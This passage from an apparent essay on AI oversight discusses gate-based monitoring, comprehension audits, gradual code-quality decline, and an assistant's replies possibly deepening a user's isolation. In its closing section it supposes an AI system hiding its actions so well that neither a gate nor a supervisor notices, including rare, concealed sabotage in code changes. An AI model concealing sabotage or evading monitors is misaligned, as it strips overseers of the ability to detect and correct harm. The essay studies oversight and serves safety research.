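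Assistance worked better in a study of default judgments, which are court rulings against people who did not respond to a lawsuit. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) found that an AI assistant helped people check the legal requirements faster and more accurately. They sometimes relied on it too much but caught most of its mistakes. The task may have suited them because they could check each requirement separately. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a method that tries to create such conditions by reducing a complicated disagreement between AI systems to simpler points that a weaker judge can verify.

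### Harm without a dangerous moment

Sometimes no single moment is dangerous enough to justify calling a human. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) had 15 AI models repeatedly extend their own programs as requirements changed. In 77% of runs, more of the program's complexity ended up in functions that were already complicated, which makes later changes harder. Each edit might look reasonable, since adding a few lines to an existing function is often the quickest way to meet a new requirement. Telling the models to write better code made their first versions cleaner but did not slow the decline.

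Harm to people can build up in the same way. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) imagine someone who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each sympathetic reply may be acceptable, but over many sessions the replies could make it harder for the person to consider another explanation. Such harm would be hard to prove. If the person becomes more isolated, the assistant may have caused it, or the person may be using the assistant because they were already isolated.

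Long tasks also give small errors more chances to occur. If each step has a 0.1% chance of introducing an unnoticed error, a run of 1,000 steps has a 63% chance of containing at least one. But *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, notes that failures do not always build up smoothly. In a simulated vending-machine business, capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes fell into a destructive loop, from which it rarely recovered. A monitor could watch for the start of such a loop.

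Low stakes do not protect against gradual harm that nobody understands. Christiano warns that a situation can deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces". Retraining corrects small mistakes only if somebody can recognise them as mistakes.

*Comprehension audits*, which Bodkin and colleagues proposed in October 2026, test whether people still understand the work they are responsible for. Independent auditors choose a piece of AI research, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, and study it before telling the team. The team must explain at short notice how it works, why they made the main decisions and what the results mean. They may use AI to find and display their work but not to answer questions. At least one member must be able to answer questions about each important aspect. If the team fails, the company pauses the release of every system that depends on the work until the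 team has fixed the problem. After repeated failures, it may also withdraw earlier releases.

The auditors can choose projects at random because they are looking for a widespread loss of understanding, not a single rare event. If a quarter of the company's projects would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the company needs 90 audits for the same chance. Random selection is no better at finding a single failing project among thousands than it was at finding the single disastrous action.

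Bodkin and colleagues also looked for signs of declining attention in open-source AI projects. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code fell by more than half, including on code with no detectable sign of AI use. Regular contributors submitted nearly three times as much code by the end, so reviewers may have been writing about as many comments as before, spread over much more code.

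No company has tried the audits yet. Teams might study hard just before a meeting, and auditors who depend on a company for income or access might hesitate to fail it. The audits also do not require anyone to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, because researchers often cannot. A team could therefore pass and still release a model with a dangerous tendency that nobody noticed.

### How much of the problem does driving cover?

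Driving is a useful model for AI oversight if human attention becomes the limit on oversight before human ability does. Bodkin and colleagues expect this with AI-written code, and a competent engineer who knew what the user wanted would probably have recognised many of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's incident log. In that case, research on gates, staffing and rare hazards applies fairly directly, although its exact numbers do not.

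Better ways of judging also need a gate because they take time. The debates that Carro and colleagues used contain up to 600 words, which take about two and a half minutes to read. Reading a debate of that length for each of a million actions would take about 42,000 hours, or 21 working years. Reading one only for each of the 10,098 moments that the gate flagged in the opening example would take about 420 hours.

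The argument against using driving as a model is that it leaves out the problem researchers developed debate to address. People who oversee a more capable AI system may not know what a safe answer looks like. In the worst case, the system hides what it does so well that neither the gate nor the supervisor detects anything unusual.

Hazards in driving are easy to judge but can still be hard to catch when they are rare. The dashcam participants missed more than half of the rare hazards, although nobody had tried to disguise them. If sabotage were well hidden and present in only one code change in 10,000, reviewers would have to overcome both concealment and rarity. Christiano started with low stakes because he could define that problem precisely and did not yet know how to formulate the problem of catastrophes, so his choice does not imply that rare hazards are the easy part of AI oversight.
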